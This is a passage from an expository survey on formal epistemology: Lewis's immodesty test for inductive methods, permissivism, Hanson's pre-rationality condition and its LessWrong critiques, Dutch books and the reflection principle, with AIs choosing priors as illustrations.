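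If the measure instead compared the agent's estimate for the pair with the truth about the pair, the agent would expect its own estimate of 5/6 to be the most accurate, so Laplace's rule would recommend itself. Lewis reports that Carnap sent him an exact expression for the error, and that the straight rule was still the only immodest method under it when the sample was empty or uniform. The two-ball case contradicts this if both the estimate and the truth are about the pair.

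The mismatch is small in a large universe, where the sample is a small part of the whole. With a thousand balls, an agent using Laplace's rule would move only from 2 to 1.994, but it would still have a reason to move, and enough moves would bring it close to zero.

### Spielman's repair

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations. He said that the corrected equations make every admissible λ-method immodest, so the criterion is "of no value". According to Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, the correction is that an agent estimating a method's accuracy should disregard how accurate the method would be in circumstances that the agent's evidence rules out.

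Under the original measure, an agent that has drawn a red ball still judges each method partly by how it would respond to samples the agent didn't draw, including samples with no red balls. With Spielman's correction, the agent considers only the circumstances it might actually be in. Like any coherent agent, it then expects its own current estimate to have the smallest squared error, so an agent with λ = 2 keeps that value, as does an agent with λ = 10.

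Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971, averaging only over samples that include the agent's actual observations, but he pointed out that this doesn't help an agent that hasn't observed anything. Spielman's result holds on any evidence. In his reply, Lewis still treats immodesty as a condition of stable trust, and adds that nobody in his right mind would trust the straight rule. But with the repair, an agent that did trust the straight rule could do so stably.

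Spielman is right that the corrected test can't help anyone choose λ, but it can still expose a bad measure of accuracy, which is roughly how Lewis used it. An AI that rewrote itself to score well on Lewis's original measure would turn a reasonable method into a dogmatic one. With the corrected measure, it would keep whatever λ its designers had chosen, even a bad one.

The result also depends on which rivals the agent considers. Suppose the only options are λ = 2 (Laplace's rule) and λ = 10, with 16 balls and no evidence. Both are immodest even under Lewis's original measure, because an agent using either one expects a larger error from the other. Laplace's rule fails only when something like λ = 1.67 is also available. Similarly, Lewis's proof never tests the anti-Laplacian method, because Carnap's conditions exclude it. If those conditions were relaxed and the scoring corrected, it would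 pass as easily as Laplace's rule.

### Can immodesty mark out the reasonable priors?

Later philosophers have mostly measured accuracy with strictly proper scoring rules, such as squared error. Every coherent prior is immodest under such a rule, so it is unclear how much passing the test counts in a prior's favor. This question has become part of a dispute about permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one response rational.

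In *Immoderately rational* (2013), Horowitz imagines a company that offers to alter your little brother's brain so that he will always believe what his evidence supports. This seems good for him, and a permissivist should be able to explain why. In *How permissive is rationality?* (2021), Pettigrew sets out Horowitz's argument that some permissivists can't. Those who accept every coherent prior can say that coherent priors are immodest and others aren't. People who think that only one prior is rational can say that it is the most accurate by its own estimate. Moderates, who accept several coherent priors but reject others, have more difficulty.

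Suppose the reasonable probabilities of rain are those from 0.6 to 0.8. An agent at 0.8 expects a move to 0.81 to add only 0.0001 to its squared error, whereas a move to 0.7 would add 0.01. It therefore prefers the unreasonable 0.81 to the reasonable 0.7, and it can't tell from its estimates of accuracy that the boundary is at 0.8. The same problem arises if we hope that an AI will reject an unreasonable prior on reflection. That hope assumes a similar boundary between reasonable and unreasonable priors, and an agent on either side would want to keep the prior it has.

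Pettigrew replies that moderates can use the reasonable priors as a group to draw the boundary. Every agent between 0.6 and 0.8 expects 0.8 to be more accurate than 0.9. For any prior outside the range, there is one inside it that all the reasonable agents prefer. But he admits that this gives no reason to care about the reasonable agents' opinions. An agent at 0.9 would use its own probabilities and conclude that the whole group was wrong.

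Pettigrew also doubts that immodesty is a virtue. He compares it to arrogance, which may be excusable in someone very competent but is one more fault in someone incompetent. He prefers to reject a prior if some alternative would be more accurate in every possible world. This test rules out no coherent prior, so a moderate needs a further requirement. One option is to limit a prior's worst possible error. If a prior gives rain a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, its squared error, summed over rain and no rain, is never above 0.72, while at 0.9 it can reach 1.62.

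An agent could also choose a prior by weighing each prior's best case against its worst. An agent that gives the best case a weight of 0.5 or less will choose a prior of 0.5 for rain. An agent that gives it a weight of 0.7 will rate 0.7 and 0.3 as equally good and better than any other prior. If 0.7 is the most weight a reasonable agent may give the best case, then priors above 0.7 or below 0.3 are unreasonable. This method excludes extreme priors, which immodesty couldn't do. But something other than the agent's prior has to set the limit on risk-taking, and an agent with a weight of 0.7 still has no reason to expect rain rather than dry weather.

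In a later book chapter, *What Is the Value of Rationality?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that accuracy-based theories are well placed to answer Horowitz. He also responds to critics who say permissivism conflicts with a duty to defer to rationality, arguing that the kind of deference their objection relies on is not a real requirement.

### Preferring your own beliefs without thinking them rational

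Schoenfield (2019), in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, defends permissivism with the example of programming a robot to form accurate beliefs. The programmer can't just tell the robot to be rational or to believe only truths, and has to describe how it should respond to its inputs. Most people have some views about this, and might want the robot to match its confidence to the known chances, for example. But suppose the robot sees one flying frog after another, all with yellow bellies. Schoenfield doubts that anyone's standards determine exactly how many frogs it should see before believing that all flying frogs have yellow bellies.

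Choosing λ presents the same problem. A programmer who has no view on whether λ should be 2 or 3 can't decide by checking for immodesty, since under Spielman's correction a robot with either value would want to keep it. Immodesty favours a particular probability only for an agent that already has one, as the robot does and the programmer doesn't. Schoenfield points out that people don't have precise probabilities for most things, such as whether it will rain in Honolulu next New Year's Day.

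She also tells a story about a missionary who offers villagers pills that would give them the uniquely rational probabilities. The missionary argues that a perfectly rational person would expect those probabilities to be the most accurate, so the villagers should too. The village chief replies that a rational person expects her own probabilities to be the most accurate, but need not expect this of the rational ones unless she is sure that hers are rational. A reliable source could have given her good reason to doubt that, by telling her that her probabilities are always within 0.1 of the rational ones but match them only a third of the time. Immodesty therefore doesn't show that being rational makes people accurate.

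Lewis's requirement may also be too strict for people who work in groups. Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that people with limited abilities may sometimes use a method that they consider less accurate than another, such as when they serve on a jury. Suppose three jurors vote independently, and two of them are right 70% of the time and the third 60%. The majority is right about 74% of the time. If the third juror copied one of the others, that juror would be right more often, but the two matching votes would always decide the verdict, so the majority would be right only 70% of the time. A juror who wants the jury to reach the right verdict therefore has a reason to keep the less accurate method.

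Christensen (2026) explains in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* that immodesty is also compatible with doubts about one's own rationality. The philosopher Adam Elga, drawing on Lewis, had suggested that people who become less confident when experts disagree with them should make an exception when the disagreement is about the principle that tells them to do this. Christensen replies that Lewis's condition is about the accuracy of the beliefs a method produces and doesn't require anyone to be confident that the method is rational.

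Christensen describes a student who is 95% confident of her answer to a disputed philosophical puzzle. She learns that over a fifth of specialists favour the opposite answer, and lowers her confidence to 75%. Some older students then persuade her that rational people stick to their own judgement and ignore evidence that they may be unreliable. She now thinks her 75% confidence is probably irrational, but she may still expect it to be more accurate than 95%. If so, her method can be immodest even though she doubts it is rational.

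This defence doesn't always work, because she might also change her mind about how to measure accuracy. Suppose the older students convince her that the right measure is absolute error. At 75% confidence, she expects an error of 0.375, and she expects that moving to 95% would reduce it to 0.275. Christensen denies that this makes her 75% confidence irrational. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should be 60% confident of heads, even though being certain of heads has a lower expected absolute error. Lewis's argument for switching applies to people who want to maximise accuracy on the measure in question, but a student can accept a bad theory of accuracy without acting on it.

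Christensen thinks people can respond sensibly to evidence about their own reliability without any theory of accuracy. Suppose a woman has watched many people do calculations while short of oxygen. They felt clear-headed, but only about one in six of their answers was correct. If she does a calculation herself and then learns she is short of oxygen, she should give her answer a probability of about 1/6, however sure of it she feels.

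## Should an agent change its prior when it learns where the prior came from?

In Christensen's example, a woman who is short of oxygen loses confidence in her answer because she knows how badly other people calculated in the same condition. An agent could also learn that its programmer chose its whole prior by tossing a coin. It would then know that nothing connected the choice to the truth, but it would have no record of past mistakes to go on.

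Philosophers have discussed similar discoveries about people. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) describes Fred, who realises that he would have formed quite different political views on essentially the same evidence if his parents, who chose their neighbourhood by tossing a coin, had settled in a more conservative one. It is natural to think that Fred should now be less confident. Schechter gives the obvious reason in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, that a belief with such a cause doesn't solely reflect the evidence. But *Irrelevant Influences* points out that upbringing and schooling affect so many beliefs that a rule against all such influence would make even careful people irrational in much of what they believe.

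A Bayesian prior comes before any evidence, so this complaint about Fred's politics applies to every prior. If only some origins should count against a prior, an agent needs a way to tell which ones. Robin Hanson proposed one in 2006.

### The pre-rationality condition

In the standard economic model of belief, each agent has a prior over the possible states of the world and learns by ruling states out. Each agent's prior is the same in every state, so no agent can be uncertain about anyone's prior, including its own. The model therefore cannot represent a woman's belief that she had an even chance of inheriting her mother's optimism or her father's pessimism.

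Hanson therefore puts the standard model inside a larger one. Each state of the larger model specifies an ordinary state of the world and each agent's prior. Hanson then imagines, for each agent, a hypothetical pre-agent that exists before the priors are assigned. The pre-agent's probabilities for the states of the larger model are its pre-prior. They represent what the agent considers reasonable to believe about the process that gave everyone their priors. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

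The pre-rationality condition connects an agent's pre-prior to its prior. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the pre-prior of agent *i*, and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>* are the priors of all *N* agents, then for every event *E*

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

If the pre-agent learned which priors everyone had received and updated on this, it would arrive at agent *i*'s prior. The agent treats receiving its prior as evidence, and its prior must be the correct response to that evidence.

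### What the agent must believe about its own prior

The left side of the equation depends on everybody's priors, but the right side depends only on agent *i*'s own. So once the pre-agent knows its own agent's prior, it can learn nothing more about any event from the other agents' priors. It does learn from its own agent's prior. If the agent might have received a prior that gave *E* a different probability, the pre-agent must think that *E* really would have been more or less likely in that case.

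Hanson illustrates this with two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Suppose Ann's prior makes an open universe 70% likely, Bob's makes it 30% likely, and the reverse assignment of priors was equally likely. Ann's pre-prior must give an open universe a probability of 70% under the actual assignment and 30% under the reverse one. By Bayes' rule, she must then believe that she had a 70% chance of getting the 70% prior if the universe is open, and a 30% chance if it is closed. Bob must believe instead that he had a 70% chance of getting that prior if the universe is open.

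If both astronomers are pre-rational, they disagree about how they got their priors as well as about the universe. Each must think that the size of the universe was related to who got which prior. Otherwise, an open universe would be equally likely whichever way the priors were assigned, and 0.7 would have to equal 0.3.

Ann can still think that Bob's prior is evidence about the universe, as long as that is only because it is correlated with her own. Suppose Bob tends to copy Ann and ends up with the same prior 80% of the time. If Ann's pre-agent learned only that Bob had the 70% prior, it would raise its probability of an open universe from 50% to 62%. But once it learned Ann's prior too, Bob's would make no difference.

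Hanson thinks this is hard to reconcile with what we know about where people's outlooks come from. If there is a gene for optimism, then under Mendel's rules children who will live in times when optimism is justified are no more likely to inherit it than other children, and siblings are equally likely to inherit it. Children also learn culture by copying the adults around them, and no children are known to be much better than others at choosing the true parts of it. If some children extract more information from their culture, that counts in the model as a difference in information, not in priors. Hanson concludes that if agents agree closely enough about where their priors came from, those priors must be identical.

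People learn about genetics long after they start having beliefs, so a pre-agent wouldn't know Mendel's rules. Hanson therefore adds background information, *B*, to both sides of the equation, so that the pre-prior updated on *B* and on who got which prior should equal the agent's prior updated on *B*. He allows that a prior based on the average genetic attitude of the species might meet this condition.

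Hanson's condition excludes combinations of a prior and a view of its origin, but it doesn't exclude any prior by itself. For any set of priors, and any probabilities of being assigned each one, we can construct a pre-prior that satisfies the condition by stipulating that, given the assigned prior, each event has the probability that prior gives it. The person whom experimenters convinced that fleas sing could satisfy the condition by believing that the experiment tends to implant this conviction in worlds where fleas do sing. This theory of the experiment is ridiculous but consistent. An agent that violates the condition can therefore become consistent by changing either its prior or its view of where the prior came from.

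Beddor proposes in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that a prior is justified if it reliably tracks features of the external world across relevantly similar situations. The flea believer can't meet this standard through a theory of the experiment, because the theory doesn't affect whether the conviction tracks anything. But an agent checking whether its own prior meets the standard would have to use that prior to work out what the world is like.

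### A prior chosen by a coin toss

Hanson's paper has no worked example of an agent that fails the condition. Wei Dai gave one on LessWrong in November 2009, in which a programmer tosses coin B to choose an AI's prior about coin A. The toss gives the AI a 0.6 probability that A will land heads, instead of 0.4. The programmer then tells the AI about coin B and insists that the two coins are unrelated.

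To be pre-rational, the AI needs a pre-prior *q* for which

$$q(\text{A heads} \mid \text{AI gets } 0.6) = 0.6 \quad \text{and} \quad q(\text{A heads} \mid \text{AI gets } 0.4) = 0.4$$

If the coins are independent, the prior the AI gets is no evidence about A, so both of these must equal *q*(A heads). But one is 0.6 and the other is 0.4, so no such pre-prior exists. The condition can hold only if the coins are correlated. If B is fair, the AI would have to believe that the programmer had a 60% chance of installing the 0.6 prior if A was going to land heads, and a 40% chance if A was going to land tails.

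The table compares what the condition requires with the views of three AIs that accept that the coins are independent.

| | Probability that A lands heads if the AI gets 0.6 | Probability that A lands heads if the AI gets 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The pre-rationality condition | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| An AI that puts heads at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| An AI that puts heads at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| An AI that thinks A is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 |

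The AI that got 0.6 fails only in the right-hand column, which describes something that didn't happen. It can update on everything the programmer said and still keep 0.6, because it treats coin B as irrelevant to coin A. If it considers the AI it might have been, it concludes that this other AI would have underestimated the chance of heads.

Dai considered blaming the programmer, who could have given the AI the same prior whichever way B landed. But nobody can apply that remedy to people, whose priors depend partly on their genes. Dai added that people will build any future Bayesian AI, so accidents of evolution will indirectly influence its prior too.

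### Hanson's correction and Dai's answer

Dai complained that the paper doesn't explain what an agent should do if it finds that it isn't pre-rational. Hanson replied in the comments that if the agent's pre-prior is reasonable, the obvious plan is to replace the prior with the probabilities the pre-prior gives, treating the old prior's name as a mere label. An AI whose pre-prior treated coin A as fair would see that it had the label "0.6", conclude that the label is no evidence about A, and move to 0.5. It would also have moved to 0.5 under the other label, so it would become pre-rational.

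Dai answered that Hanson's plan doesn't work for the AI in the example. Its pre-prior gives heads a probability of 0.6 under either label, so when it follows the plan it gets 0.6 again. Dai seems right, because the plan corrects the prior only if the agent's pre-prior view of coin A comes from somewhere other than the prior, and this AI has no other source.

The AI couldn't become pre-rational by changing only its own probability, even if it wanted to. Suppose it moved to 0.5 but would have stayed at 0.4 if coin B had landed the other way. It would then think that heads had a 50% chance in a case where it would have believed 40%, which still violates the condition. To meet the condition, every AI that the programmer might have built has to end up with the same probability.

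### Two AIs from a lottery

Yudkowsky replied to Dai with an example in which one prior is clearly better than the other. A lottery with three-digit tickets gives away kits for building AIs. Rational Riana wins one and builds an AI that believes any ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the draw had gone differently, Superstitious Sally, who thinks that tickets in her hand are especially lucky, would have won the kit. Her AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance.

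Riana's AI knows all this and concludes that Sally's AI would simply have been wrong, which Yudkowsky considers quite rational. But to meet Hanson's condition, Riana's AI would have to believe that if Sally had won the kit, her next ticket really would have had a 1 in 10 chance of winning. It fails the test because it is right about lotteries. Yudkowsky likewise thinks he would have held many less rational beliefs if he had been born in the Dark Ages, and he sees no reason to take those beliefs as evidence about what the world would have been like.

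Hanson accepted this, writing that by his definition an agent fails to be pre-rational if it reasonably thinks that a crazy programmer would have given it crazy beliefs. He said his main purpose was to support the claim that people who aren't crazy, and who commonly believe this about one another, don't knowingly persist in disagreeing. Others had objected that such people could reasonably have different priors, and he meant the paper to rebut that objection.

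This concession matters for the hope that an AI will correct its own prior. The general condition rejects Riana's AI, whose prior is reasonable. Restricting the condition to sane agents avoids this, but then someone has to decide which agents are sane, and Sally's AI would judge itself sane. It also doesn't consider Riana's AI more rational than itself. Dai noted that the Dark Ages case is different, because a medieval Yudkowsky might have agreed that the modern one was more rational.

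### Would the same argument apply to values?

Six days after the first post, Dai published a second post asking whether pre-rationality is itself rational. Dai argued that if an agent should treat its prior as something that could have been assigned differently, it should treat its utility function the same way. But a utility function doesn't change when an agent learns new facts, so every version of a person who might have been born with a different mix of their parents' genes would need to have the same values, which Dai considered absurd.

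Hanson replied that values can reasonably vary with the agent because they are about the agent, but beliefs are about the world and shouldn't change if the world stays the same. He acknowledged that an agent's choices don't reveal how to separate its beliefs from its values. He explains why in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post he wrote twelve years after publishing his paper. Expected utility adds up products of probability and utility, so one can raise a probability and lower the matching utility without affecting any decision.

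A bet gains 1 if coin A lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. An AI that assigns heads a probability of 0.6 values the bet at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A second AI assigns heads a probability of 0.4, but cares 1.5 times as much about what happens if A lands heads and two-thirds as much about what happens if it lands tails. It values the bet at (0.4 × 1.5) − (0.6 × 2/3), which is also 0.6 − 0.4, and the two AIs would agree about every other bet on the coin. If coin B had set how much the second AI cares about each outcome, instead of setting a belief, Hanson's argument would give that AI no reason to change.

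Hanson is surely right that people mean different things by "unlikely" and "unimportant". But for an artificial agent, the distinction may depend on how its designers choose to describe the agent, and the argument works only if they say that the coin set one of the agent's beliefs.

The second post also suggests how an AI might become pre-rational. The two AIs the programmer might have built are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have too. If one moved to 0.55, its mirror image would move to 0.45, so 0.5 is the only number they can agree on.

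Such an agreement would lower the expected squared error, averaged over the two ways coin B could have landed. The AI at 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 for itself and 0.28 for the AI at 0.4, an average of 0.26. If both moved to 0.5, the average would be 0.25. The AI at 0.4 gets the same figures from its own estimates, so each prefers the agreement, but only if it cares how accurate the AI would have been had coin B landed the other way. An AI that cares only about the actual case expects its error to rise from 0.24 to 0.25, with no benefit to offset the increase. Dai was unsure whether the agents would have to change their beliefs at all, or could get the same benefit by coordinating their actions.

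### A motive to change

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018), Demski shares Hanson's unease about Dai's AI but agrees with Dai that the AI has no motive to change its prior. It already obeys the laws of probability, and it expects that changing its prior to 0.5 would make it less accurate. An agent that revises its prior only to fix violations of those laws will never find a reason to do so.

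Demski also finds it odd that the condition concerns pre-priors. Real agents have no pre-prior, so it is unclear why they should care if an imaginary predecessor would disagree with them. Yet people who hear Hanson's argument often feel that it applies to them.

Hanson's brain-probe example suggests why. He observes that if you knew someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to reverse the change. You would still have many beliefs that the probe didn't touch, including beliefs about probes and about how well your earlier judgement worked, and these would give you reason to see the new prior as damage. Dai's AI never had any other view of coin A, so it has no earlier view to restore.

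A designer could supply that standpoint in the way shown by Demski's example of a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Suppose one of the robot's memory cells holds the number 0.6 as the chance that a coin will land heads. The designer sets the robot's overall probabilities so that heads has a probability of 0.6 if no ray has struck the cell and 0.5 if one has. When the robot finds evidence of a strike, ordinary updating changes its probability of heads to 0.5. In Hanson's terms, the fact that a ray struck the cell is the background information *B*.

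A programmer could build Dai's AI the same way. The AI would treat the 0.6 in its files as a report from the programmer, who might have studied coin A or might have tossed coin B. If it thought these equally likely, and equally likely to produce a 0.6, it would start with a 55% probability of heads. If it then learned that the programmer had tossed coin B, it would drop to 50%. This AI can correct itself because it treats the 0.6 as evidence rather than as its prior. Its actual prior includes a view about when to trust the number, and a programmer had to choose that too. Similarly, a ray that damaged the robot's rule for interpreting strikes could leave it unable to repair anything.

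In the comments, Hanson defended proposing a condition without a method for meeting it. He argued that rationality is too hard to solve all at once, so researchers should collect constraints on it one at a time. Demski replied that Dai had asked only for advice to one AI that already obeyed all the usual rules, not for a way to make any agent rational. He compared Hanson's paper to John Nash's first account of equilibrium in games, which nobody should have expected to explain how players reach one. But he added that it would count against the condition if nobody could ever explain how an agent becomes pre-rational. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* ends by asking whether some condition on an agent's own prior, with no pre-prior involved, would make the agent update to pre-rationality once it learned the right facts about its origin.

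### Who benefits from averaging?

Hanson's remark about the species average suggests a simpler remedy. If an agent's prior differs from others' only by chance, perhaps it should adopt the average of the priors it might have had. Demski thinks something like this is reasonable when two people find that their beliefs differ only because of genetic luck.

A commenter called zulupineapple tested the idea with a thought experiment. At birth, each person rolls a six-sided die for every proposition and divides the result by ten to get a prior, so a 6 gives a probability of 0.6. The average prior is 0.35. Zulupineapple asked why anyone should expect 0.35 to be more accurate than the prior they rolled, since neither has any connection to the truth.

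Demski answered that averaging reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged, so it lowers the expected squared error. If a proposition is true, people who keep their rolls have an average squared error of 0.452, compared with 0.423 if they all adopt the average, 0.35. If it is false, the figures are 0.152 and 0.123. The improvement is about 0.029 either way, which is the variance of the priors. So someone who hasn't rolled yet can see that averaging is better, even if they know nothing about the proposition.

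The calculation changes once a person has rolled and uses the result as a probability. The table shows the squared error each person then expects from keeping their prior and from moving to 0.35.

| Prior | Expected error if they keep it | Expected error if they move to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.153 |
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.183 |
| 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.273 |
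| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.303 |

Everyone expects to lose by moving, and the average expected loss is 0.029, exactly what someone who hadn't rolled would expect them to gain. Both calculations are correct. Someone who hasn't rolled averages over the rolls a person might have made, while someone who has rolled takes that roll as given and trusts it. An AI that has only the prior its programmer installed is like someone who has rolled.

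A group of actual people might still agree to average their priors. The person who rolled a 6 expects the group's average error to be 0.332 if everyone keeps their own prior and 0.303 if everyone moves to 0.35. That person would vote for a rule requiring everyone to average, though they would rather be exempt. Such an agreement is easier to justify than a bargain with an AI that nobody built, because the other members of the group exist and their mistakes have consequences.

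Averaging also doesn't correct bias. The 0.35 comes from dividing by ten, and if people divided by a hundred, the average would be 0.035. LessWrong's *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI with an optimism setting between −100 and +100, which a drunk programmer chose by mashing the number pad. The setting skews the AI's view of anything it hasn't yet learned about. Switching to the average of its possible settings would protect the AI from an extreme one, but the way the setting was chosen gives no reason to think the world matches that average.

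The result also depends on the measure of error. Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of argument for averaging by pointing to a measure under which it fails. Suppose all that matters is whether a person gives the truth a probability above one half. If a proposition is true, one person in six succeeds by rolling a 6, and after averaging nobody does. Demski replied that in practice most measures are convex, which means the error of an average is never greater than the average of the errors.

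Another commenter, Dacyn, argued for trusting the species average in particular. Dacyn reasoned that if people's beliefs are reliable at all, it is because evolution favoured accurate ones, and that averaging would remove individual noise while keeping whatever evolution got right. Zulupineapple replied that this works only for subjects on which mistakes affected survival, and that an educated adult could do better by leaving toddlers out of the average. Both arguments use information about how the priors arose and how well they work, which the dice players don't have.

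Demski concluded that averaging is better than doing nothing if those are the only options, but that a Bayesian update is better than both. An update can end up far from the average. If two people start at 50% and independent evidence takes each of them to 80%, the average is 80%, but someone who combines their evidence should be 94% confident. In the dice example there is no evidence to combine, so a person who rolled a 6 and knows that everyone else rolled dice too can learn all their numbers, update correctly, and remain at 0.6.

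## Which ways of updating does the test rule out?

An agent that learns its prior came from a die roll can keep the prior and still be consistent. The test is much stricter about how the agent updates that prior. If an agent foresees that it will respond to some evidence in a way that is a mistake by its present probabilities, it has a reason to rewrite itself before the evidence arrives.

### A loss the agent can see coming

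Suppose an agent thinks that an event *E* has a 50% chance of happening, and that a hypothesis *H* is 60% likely to be true if *E* happens. Under Bayes' rule, the agent would give *H* a probability of 60% after seeing *E*. But the agent knows that a quirk in its code will make it give *H* a probability of 40% instead.

A bookmaker who also knows about the quirk offers the agent two bets that the agent considers fair. The first is a ticket that costs 0.60 and pays 1 if *H* is true, with a refund if *E* doesn't happen. The second is an even bet of 0.10 that *E* will happen. If *E* happens, the bookmaker then offers 0.40 for a ticket on *H*, which the agent now considers a fair price.

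| | *E* and *H* | *E* but not *H* | No *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket the agent buys at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Even bet on *E* | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Ticket the agent sells at 0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 | No bet |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A set of bets like this, in which each bet is fair by the agent's own probabilities but the bets together are certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book. The guaranteed loss is the probability of *E* multiplied by the gap between the two probabilities for *H*, here 0.5 × 0.2. Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The argument assumes that the agent will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive things and can't be mistaken about which.

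Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent would foresee the bookmaker's plan and turn down the early bets. But the agent has a reason to fix the quirk even if it never gambles. The accuracy version of Brown's proof implies that the agent expects a successor that moves to 60% to be more accurate than one that moves to 40%, so it would build a successor that updates properly.

The bookmaker profits because the agent's response to *E* doesn't match its prior, whether or not the prior is good. If the agent had thought all along that *H* was 40% likely given *E*, it could move to 40% without exposing itself to a certain loss, even if *H* nearly always follows *E*. Similarly, the anti-Laplacian agent will bet heavily on white after ten red balls, and a bookmaker who knows that the urn is mostly red will probably profit. But no set of bets guarantees a profit, because the agent always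 intended to bet that way.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a similar Dutch book in 1984 to defend a strong form of the reflection principle, which he called Reflection. If *P*<sub>0</sub> stands for an agent's present probabilities and *P*<sub>1</sub> for its later ones, then

$$P_0(H \mid P_1(H) = r) = r$$

Reflection requires an agent's current probability for *H*, conditional on its later giving *H* a probability of *r*, to be *r*. This implies a weaker form, that the agent's current probability is the weighted average of those it may hold later. The agent with the quirk violates Reflection because it will give *H* a probability of 40% only if it sees *E*, so its current probability for *H*, conditional on its later being at 40%, is 60%.

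Critics have found cases in which obeying Reflection would be foolish. In Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure they will take LSQ tonight shouldn't already be 99% confident that they can fly. In William Talbott's example, a diner eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, which would leave her 10% confident that she had it tonight. She shouldn't be only 10% confident now, while she can see the spaghetti on her plate.

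Yet a bookmaker can also exploit an agent that gives the sensible answer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will slip it LSQ, and a 1% chance that it can fly, whether or not it gets the drug. It sells a ticket on being able to fly for 0.01, valid only if it gets the drug, and bets 0.49 at even odds that it will get the drug. If it gets the drug, it willingly buys the ticket back for 0.99. It loses 0.49 either way.

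*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) argues that these two Dutch books reveal different faults. The two cases differ in whether the bets the agent actually accepts would have lost money however the facts had turned out. An agent that has seen *E* and moved to 40% has accepted three bets that lose 0.10 whether or not *H* is true. Briggs calls this incoherence. An agent that escapes the drug has accepted only the two early bets, which would have won it 0.50 if it had been drugged and couldn't fly. It would have lost money in that case only because the drug would have made it accept another bet. Briggs calls this self-doubt, meaning the agent suspects that it is, or will become, incoherent.

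Reflective consistency rules out a faulty updating rule, but not an agent's doubts about that rule, which can be reasonable. An agent that foresees a fault in its updating should remove the fault if it can edit its own code. If it can't, it does better to expect the fault than to trust whatever it will later believe.

Briggs proposes a qualified principle that allows for this. An agent must obey Reflection if it is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and that its evidence will be true. This requirement follows from the laws of probability for an agent that knows its own present probabilities. An agent that is less certain should subtract from its later probability the amount by which it expects that probability to overshoot what the evidence supports.

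For example, you might be 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and know that he is eloquent enough to make you certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. The evidence will then support a 95% probability of heads, but you will be certain of heads. So your probability for heads now, given that you will become certain of it, should be 95%.

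Christensen had explained the counterexamples differently, arguing that beliefs held at different times don't have to fit together any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs replies that nobody could plan or draw inferences unless their earlier and later selves cohered better than two strangers. This reply seems especially strong for an agent choosing its successor, because the agent decides now what the later beliefs will be.

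*In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) avoids the dispute by treating Reflection as a constraint on the agent's present opinions. The later probabilities may be ones the agent plans to adopt or ones it is certain it will have, but in both cases it assesses them from its current point of view, which is also the one used in the test for priors. Huttegger adds that the mathematics covers only information the agent can already express, so it doesn't apply to an agent that expects to acquire new concepts. Van Fraassen's later argument (1995) doesn't use Dutch books and also covers opinions too vague to have exact probabilities.

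### Who decides whether a change is an improvement?

With these qualifications, an agent need not defer to a later self that has forgotten things or taken a drug. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking principle, under which an agent that thinks its judgement has got worse should return to its earlier beliefs when it learns what they were. Forward-looking Reflection applies to changes that the agent itself judges to be for the better.

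Spohn leaves room for a separate argument about whether the agent has decided correctly, but the principles don't settle it. Suppose an engineer replaces the anti-Laplacian agent's prior with Laplace's rule. The change is damage that the agent should undo if judged by the old prior, but an improvement it should keep if judged by the new one. Spohn's principle gives each version of the agent the answer that its own prior favours.

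Spohn also points out that some sequences of changes fit neither principle. If an agent forgets one thing and then learns another, its original self can neither fully trust the final beliefs nor dismiss them. It would have to work out what it would have believed if it had learned the new fact without forgetting the old one.

The agent may also be unsure what it believes. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) consider someone who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but will stay at 50% if it lands tails. Her probability of heads is now 50%, but her expected later probability is 75%. A bookmaker could first have her bet 0.25 on tails at even odds and then, if the coin lands tails, sell her a worthless ticket on heads for 0.50. She would lose 0.25 whichever way the coin landed.

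In a fair version of the argument, the bookmaker can't see the coin if she can't. But she would have charged 1 for a ticket on heads if the coin had landed heads, so he can infer from any other price that it landed tails. She could make the same inference and correct herself, but if she doesn't, she loses money. She escapes this dilemma only if the bookmaker has to commit to his offers before seeing her prices.

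Zollman and Dorst contrast her with an unstable agent, who always knows her own probabilities but later takes seriously a possibility she had ruled out. The unstable agent loses in every version of the argument. They conclude that a lasting failure of Reflection may be rational only for an agent whose actions don't reliably follow its beliefs. This exception is harder to justify for an agent that can inspect its own code, although inspection might not make its actions more reliable.

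### Does survival call for a special rule?

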